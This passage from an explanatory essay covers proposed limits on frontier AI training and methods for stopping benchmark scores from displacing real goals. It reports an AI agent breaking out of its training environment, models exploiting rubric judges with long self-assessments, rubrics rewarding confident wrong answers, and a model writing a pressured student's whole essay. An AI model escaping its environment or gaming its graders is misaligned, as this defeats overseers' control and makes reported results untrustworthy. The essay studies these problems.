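Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. That AI could then help build more capable ones without anyone crossing the perplexity limit.

Researchers would also keep finding better pretraining methods that the limit kept them from using at full scale. Suppose companies stopped at 0.76 for a year and found improvements worth another 0.156, the recent yearly rate. When the limit lifted, the next model could arrive at about 0.60, skipping the range where Pachocki expects new and unknown abilities. In the meantime, rivals who ignored the limit might steal the unused methods.

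Larsen and colleagues would counter this by restricting research into better pretraining methods as well as the training runs themselves. A rule could also cover the computing power used for reinforcement learning, which inspectors could check from a company's records. Both measures would intrude much further into a company's work than a test on a sample of text, and companies would probably resist them harder.

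Larsen and colleagues still favour OpenAI's proposal, even in its simple form, as long as a reasonable third party enforces it. They accept that it is incomplete and that companies could game it, but they expect auditors to catch the worst cheating and the rules to improve with use. Their main worry about starting with an incomplete limit is that it might crowd out better ones, but they think it is more likely to make further limits easier to add. This seems a fair answer to someone who would reject the limit outright, but Kaplan doesn't, since Anthropic also wants shared measures for pacing AI development.

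### What the two companies have at stake

Both companies are helping to write a rule that they would have to follow. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September, at "a real competitive cost". According to Constantin, the pause followed an incident in which an AI agent broke out of its training environment. A shared limit would hold back OpenAI's rivals in a similar way. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the loss figures also gave competitors a better idea of where OpenAI stands.

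Anthropic already had its own measures, which it began reporting in September. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes them as covering how much of Anthropic's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Kaplan's alternative overlaps with these measures, and the comparison with OpenAI's models uses Anthropic's own capability index. That is a reason to look for other evidence. Epoch AI and Ivanov provide some on omission, since they used a different index and reached a similar conclusion.

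The two companies' interests don't determine who should do the checking. OpenAI's essay gives no figure for the first limit and doesn't say who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Kaplan's reply does mention outside evaluators working inside the companies.

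Anthropic has already tried a similar outside check. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company and published its findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Perplexity might suit outside checks better than most measures, because an evaluator could publish a single number without revealing how the company achieved it.

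The argument has continued since Kaplan's reply. On December 6, Lorica (2026) wrote in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of AI development done by AI, and people's ability to monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. The next day, *MIT Technology Review* published an interview in which Pachocki again called for companies to agree on a stopping point.

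So far there is no sign of redefinition. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", which could encourage people to treat the two as the same, but Pachocki's essay lists four problems with the measure. It is hard to compare across companies, it doesn't correspond to particular abilities, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. It would be a sign of redefinition if a limit were in force and a company responded to staff reports that they could no longer monitor a model by saying that its perplexity was still within the limit.

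## Ways to keep the goal separate from the score

If the rule also stated the limit's purpose, such as keeping models within people's ability to monitor them, it would be easier to challenge a company that answered its staff's warnings by citing its perplexity score. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep attention on a goal once people start working to raise a score. All of them have drawbacks, and most of the evidence for them is worked examples.

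### Stating the claim first

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim someone wants to make and ask what evidence would support it. They first ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable, which they call a criterion, or about a construct such as reasoning. They then ask whether the test measures that same thing and, if not, what connects the two. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the test measures.

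Suppose a company reports that its model scored 90% on the MedQA exam questions. It might want to make any of these claims:

- *The model can answer new exam questions of this kind.* The test measures this directly, so the company only has to show that the questions cover the syllabus and that fresh ones give similar results.
- *People who describe their symptoms to the model will identify the right condition.* This is measurable but different, so the company needs evidence that one score predicts the other. In the British study of people using chatbots at home, it mostly didn't.
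- *The model is good at diagnosis.* This is about a construct, so the company also has to show that the score agrees with other measures of diagnosis and doesn't just reflect memory for textbook facts.

A test that can't support the third claim may still support the first. This makes the method useful for existing benchmarks, because the people who make claims about the results often didn't build the test. Designers of new benchmarks can write down what the test excludes, such as questioning the patient. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, lists defining the phenomenon first among its eight recommendations, so that people who later adopt a benchmark can tell whether it covers their use.

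Writing a definition is inexpensive, but judging the evidence takes expertise. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings subjective and warn that no checklist is sufficient. Claims about constructs also need an account of how abilities relate to one another and to observable behaviour. Psychologists have developed such accounts for human intelligence, but none is established for AI.

*Measurement to Meaning* applies the method to several benchmarks but doesn't test whether it changes anyone's behaviour. There is reason to doubt that it would, since governments ignored the long report that explained the limits of the Human Development Index. A list of exclusions would probably change behaviour more if it had consequences, for example if a hospital's contract required separate evidence for each part of the job that the benchmark excludes.

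### A card for a tutoring benchmark

Raman and colleagues' proposed BenchmarkCards make exclusions easier to act on. The benchmark's designers fill in one column once, and anyone considering a system fills in the other for their own setting. This is a card for the imaginary benchmark of 500 homework transcripts, completed by a school that wants an AI tutor for a year. The last two rows add to the questions in Raman and colleagues' example.

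| Question | Designers' answer | Does it hold at the school? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | Comparing systems that respond to twelve-year-olds' mistakes in maths | Partly. The school wants a tutor for whole lessons |
| Where do the examples come from? | Researchers collected written mistakes from pupils | Unknown. The school's pupils may make different mistakes |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Yes, each shows the pupil's mistake | No. Pupils skip steps and don't say when they are guessing |
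| One reply or a conversation? | One reply | No. Pupils ask again when they don't get the answer |
| Does the test treat the reply as the end result? | Yes, no pupil reads it | No. A pupil has to understand the hint and use it |
| What outcome does it measure? | Points for finding the error, withholding the answer and giving a hint | No. The school wants pupils to remember fractions next month |
| Have developers trained on the rubric? | Not known | The school should ask each company |
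| When will the designers review the test? | No date set | The school should check that it still fits current lessons |

The school would then evaluate the tutor in stages. It would first test what it could from conversations alone, perhaps by collecting 50 of its pupils' chats and marking the replies with the same rubric. If the tutor scored 71% on the benchmark but 50% on these chats, the developer would have to fix that before anyone paid for a trial. Next, the school would list its assumptions about what pupils do with the replies and look for studies that had already tested them. It would run a trial only for the most important untested assumption.

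Raman and colleagues answer the objection about cost by noting that the early stages need only a few samples. They also suggest a shared database of trials, so that each school or hospital doesn't have to repeat them. Somebody would still have to pay for the last stage, which a small school couldn't afford. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the cards, and their numerical example comes from a single study.

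### Keeping one measure out of training

A card can't stop developers from training on the benchmark, but they can hold back a second measure of the same goal. They would choose this measure before tuning the system and take it from a different source, such as teachers' opinions of whole lessons or a test that pupils take a month later. People who don't work on the system would run the measure, and the developers would write down in advance how large a drop in its score would stop a release.

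*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is good evidence that checking answers against held-back criteria can catch a problem. In that paper, medical answers got worse by physicians' held-back criteria while their checklist score rose. OpenAI's testers gave a similar warning before the GPT-4o update, but no rule required the company to act on it.

A held-back measure becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a tutor are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring version will on average score about 3.7 points above its true level by luck. If developers release it because of that score, they have started optimising for the measure even though they never trained on it. To avoid this, they need to check the measure rarely or replace its items after each use.

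Patients' recovery and pupils' later learning are the hardest measures to distort, but the slowest to collect. By the end of a trial that lasts a school year, the developer may have already replaced the model being tested. This is a serious problem if the trial is meant to help choose a model.

Testing old models matters less when a study's purpose is to check a faster measure. The British health study tested old models, but it still gives a reason to distrust exam scores. Medical researchers similarly check whether a quick laboratory result predicts survival, then use that result in later trials. Khan Academy could check whether success on the next question predicts marks at the end of term, and keep using that measure only if it does. It would need to repeat the check periodically, because a measure that predicted learning for one tutor may no longer do so after developers have spent a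 year trying to raise scores on it.

### Testing whether a score is safe to train on

A score that accurately compares finished systems can still be a bad training reward, so developers need to test it separately for that use. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes such a test for rubrics marked by language models. Every 20 training steps, the researchers give the model questions from outside its training data. The judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different model family both mark the answers. The researchers track both scores, the gap between them, and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects.

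Suppose a developer trains a model on one judge's scores and uses a second judge only to check progress, and both give the model about 50 points at the start. If the training judge gives it 75 after 100 steps and the second judge gives it 52, nearly all of the improvement is specific to the training judge's scoring. The developer can stop there, having lost only a short training run.

*Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that the second judge isn't ground truth. Two language models may reward the same flaws, and both will miss anything the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that better judges reduced undeserved credit but didn't remove the preference for the untrained model's answers. So some checking has to be done without the rubric.

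Before training a model, developers can also check whether bad answers score well. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models on questions that the available evidence can't answer, so an honest reply has to admit that it can't. In one example, a reply that confidently stated a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points higher than the honest one. A developer who saw that result would know not to train on the rubric.

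An even simpler test would have exposed the flaw in the tutoring index that rewarded repetition. Its designers could have worked out the highest-scoring lesson plan on paper, seen that it repeated the same activity five times in a row, and shown it to a teacher. This works only for scores simple enough to solve by hand. For more complex scores, finding no problems with a small model is weak evidence that a larger one will behave the same way, because the larger model may find ways to raise the score that the small one couldn't.

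### Publishing the results for every item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that anyone who reports a benchmark score should also publish each question, the model's answer and the mark it received. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

One example is a set of puzzles meant to test simple deduction. A puzzle states which animals fear which others, adds that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models tended to solve them, the groups corresponded to the animal in the answer. One group contained only puzzles whose answer was "sheep", and in another the answer was almost always "wolf". Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name, a pattern that could not be seen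 in the total scores.

Stored answers also let researchers check a score years later, as Pozzobon and colleagues did with Perspective's toxicity rankings. The effect of Perspective's updates would have been very hard to find if only the percentages had been kept.

Faulty questions are another reason to publish item-level results. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, report that about 8.8% of the word problems in GSM8K have faults, including an answer key that accepts "$7" but not "$7.00". They report that removing these problems lifts the DeepSeek-R1 model from ninth place out of eleven to second. But removal alone can't explain the printed scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.9% on the full set, so even if it had failed every faulty problem, removing them could raise its score only to 88.7% (80.9 ÷ 91.2), which would put it seventh. The paper gives it 94.6%.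 The researchers may also have corrected the marking of other answers, which anyone with the item-level results could quickly check.

Publishing questions risks contamination, since models may train on them, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. The item-level paper suggests restricting access or delaying publication for a fixed period. It also notes that developers can filter known questions out of their training data more easily than secret ones. The extra work is mainly converting and uploading answers that evaluators already have.

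Item-level results can also make testing cheaper. Truong and colleagues report that about 31 well-chosen questions from a safety benchmark of 4,985 were enough to measure models with 95% reliability. The savings could pay for teachers' or patients' time. However, the method tends to select questions that distinguish efficiently between models. A shortened medical test might drop a question about a rare emergency because every model gets it right, and nobody would notice if a later model got it wrong.

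### Letting other people define the goal

All these methods can leave the definition of success with the people who build the benchmark. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) describe a platform where clinicians, teachers and others can propose what to measure without knowing how to build a test. Contributors define the behaviour, cite evidence that it matters and give examples of good and bad responses.

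A language model turns these proposals and existing benchmarks into specific criteria, which the project's own experts review. Another model plays a teenager or an adult and talks to the system under test for up to six turns, trying to make it fail. A third model judges the conversation. The version published in October 2026 has 809 criteria and was used to test ten models in 48,540 conversations.

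For learning, ImpactBench defines guiding a student's reasoning as desired behaviour and doing the student's work as undesired. The models did worse on this than on any other subject, showing the desired behaviour in 45.9% of the relevant conversations and avoiding the undesired behaviour in only 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline kept pressing Claude Sonnet 5. The model first asked for the student's ideas but eventually wrote the whole essay, which would have counted as a success on a benchmark that scored the essay.

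These figures come from tests that deliberately pressured the chatbots, so they don't show how often chatbots do this in ordinary use. ImpactBench also measures what models do, not what happens to people afterwards. Anyone affected by AI may contribute, but the call for proposals mainly targeted known experts, researchers and organisations, so ImpactBench isn't yet good evidence of what pupils or patients would choose to measure.

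#### When the panel disagrees

Experts may not agree on the goal or on how to recognise it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked 19 outside experts to review samples of the conversations. On the four criteria that several experts reviewed, pairs of experts agreed between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time, least often on guiding a student's learning. The experts thought only 20 of 33 sets of examples adequately tested what they were meant to.

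Clearer instructions would reduce some of this disagreement. But one teacher may want a tutor to let a pupil struggle while another wants it to step in, and a better rubric can't resolve that. A benchmark could report a separate score for each view, so that schools have to choose between them openly. This makes the results harder to use, and a ministry that has to write one rule for every school will still need to choose. But it would at least be making a decision about teaching, and people could hold it responsible for that decision.

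#### When people adopt the richer score

A broader measure can also become a goal in itself. ImpactBench advises against relying on one overall ranking, but its public website summarises each model in an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− overall and an F for promoting learning, and a busy head teacher may remember only the overall grade.

The overall result also depends on how much weight each part gets. Luna came second at avoiding harmful behaviour when every conversation counted equally, but fourth on the same answers when each source benchmark counted equally.

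Models can learn to exploit detailed criteria too. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote long assessments of their own answers to fool the judge. They also cite work showing that fixed rubrics become outdated as a model changes during training. Adding more criteria may therefore only postpone the problem.

Using several measures may still be better than using one. In the accounting experiments, managers paid on several measures were less prone to surrogation, which means treating a measure as the goal itself. That benefit may depend on keeping the measures separate, because combining them into a total gives people a single number to pursue again.

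### Setting a date for review

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that RealToxicityPrompts could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT by 2023, yet researchers still used it widely after 2024. If its makers had set a review date, someone would have had to explain why it was still worth using.

A benchmark could be published with such a date and with conditions for an earlier review. Desai and colleagues used one possible condition when they compared 56 benchmarks and dropped four of them because the best model scored barely higher than the median one (a gap below 0.05 on a normalised scale). Another could be evidence that the activity itself had changed, as may have happened with university English.

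The benchmark's makers should also keep the original definition, the list of exclusions and the first users' complaints in a dated file, because reviewers would need a record from before people got used to the rubric.

Retiring a benchmark breaks the comparison with older results. Its makers can reduce the damage by running the old and new tests side by side for a while. Users of Perspective can do this only until the end of December. A replacement may also be no better, as OpenAI found with SWE-Bench Pro. Companies sometimes drop flawed benchmarks, but nobody has tested whether fixed retirement dates make them do so sooner.

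### What rankings can still tell

Many complaints about benchmarks concern the scores themselves. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the usual complaints, including gaming and poor transfer to the real world. In a shorter essay of the same name from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts them all but argues that benchmarks have still worked, because a ranking can be informative even when the scores aren't.

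The best evidence that model rankings carry over from one benchmark to another comes from image recognition. A model's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one. But models that ranked highly on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things like frogs and trucks, mostly also ranked highly on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a set of noisy pictures from the web, to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same.

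On this view, a benchmark can leave out much of a task and still guide progress, as long as whatever improves the tested part also improves the rest. It also lets thousands of researchers easily test whether a new idea works. Some newer results fit this argument. When Ding removed unfair tests from a coding benchmark, the scores changed but the models' ranking held up.

Hardt recognises that language models have weakened the argument. Developers train them on different and often unknown data, so one model may rank higher only because it was trained on more material like the test. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) accepts Hardt's case for rankings but says rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it, which is possible only if a company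 allows outsiders to train its model.

Another weakness of rankings that combine many tasks is that adding other models can reverse the order of two models whose results haven't changed. If the lowest total of ranks wins, and model A beats model B on two tests but loses to it on a third, A wins with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 against B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If two weak models are then added that come last on the first two tests but land between B and A on the third, A's total rises to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, B's stays at 5, and B wins.

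Hardt also warns that language models acting as judges favour themselves. ImpactBench's judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten models ranked and came second, behind another GPT-5.6 model. That doesn't prove favouritism, and the judge matched the outside experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of the reviewed cases, but a judge that wasn't being ranked would have removed the doubt.

A benchmark can rank models consistently and still measure the wrong thing. In one fairness test, models use details such as age, race, sex and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and they score lower if their predictions differ between groups. A model with more information about real inequality may make more unequal predictions and so rank lower. Desai and colleagues found that models that ranked higher on knowledge tests tended to rank lower on this test, and that this relationship was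 stronger than the one between this test and other bias tests.

They checked this by calculating

difference = average strength of correlation with tests of the rival concept − average strength of correlation with tests of the claimed concept

A positive result suggests that the test may have the wrong label. The result was 0.14 for the income test, with knowledge as the rival concept, and 0.15 for BBQ accuracy, with reasoning as the rival. The main findings also held when older and newer models were analysed separately, so repeating the rankings on a new generation of models wouldn't have exposed the problem.

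Hardt's defence is therefore strongest for researchers comparing methods on a task whose meaning is settled, such as recognising a frog. It is weaker when people disagree about the task, and it can't establish whether the top-ranked system is good enough for a hospital to use.

### Measuring whether people's idea of a task changes

Few studies have measured whether benchmarks change how evaluators or developers define a task. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, written for the European Commission's research centre, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues review about 110 publications on the flaws of benchmarks. They stress that benchmarks help shape the world they describe by influencing how developers train, tune and apply models. This is mainly evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks. To show that benchmarks also change what people count as success, researchers would have to ask them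 what success means before a score is introduced and again after they have used it for some time.

A study could begin with 60 schools that are about to adopt AI tutors. The researchers would randomly choose 30 to receive a monthly score based on the three-point homework rubric, while the other 30 used the same tutors and received the scores a year later. Before the first score arrived, and again after a year, about ten staff at each school would do three things:

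- describe good tutoring in their own words, for readers who don't know which group the school is in or when the answer was written
- choose between pairs of tutors for a school in another town, where one tutor has the higher rubric score and the other's pupils remember more after a month
- read a report that pupils who did well with a tutor had forgotten the material, and decide whether anyone should look into it

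The pairs matter most because people may still describe their values the same way while judging each case by the score. Participants would see what the pupils remembered, so they couldn't defend the higher rubric score as a useful prediction of it. Having participants choose for another school would remove most of the reward for pleasing their own.

Suppose both groups chose the tutor with better retention 70% of the time at the start. A year later, the schools with scores do so 50% of the time and the others 68%. The estimated effect of the scores is

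(50 − 70) − (68 − 70) = −18 percentage points

If the standard deviation of the change across schools were 15 points, the margin of error with 30 schools in each group would be about 8 points, so the study could detect an effect of this size. The researchers would then withdraw the scores for six months and ask staff to choose again. If staff went back to choosing the tutor with better retention, using the score had probably been a convenient habit. If they didn't, there would be a much stronger case that the score had redefined what they counted as success.

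A third group of schools could receive the same scores along with a completed card and a held-back test of what pupils remember. This would test whether these remedies keep people's idea of tutoring from narrowing or only improve the documentation. The study would need more schools, and staff who knew its purpose might give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

AI companies would be harder to study, because there are few of them and they couldn't easily work without scores for a year. Researchers could instead ask for records of release decisions in which test results conflicted with staff concerns, then compare the reasons people gave before and after the company adopted a benchmark. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes one such decision. A useful study would need dozens of them, including those where the concerned staff were wrong.
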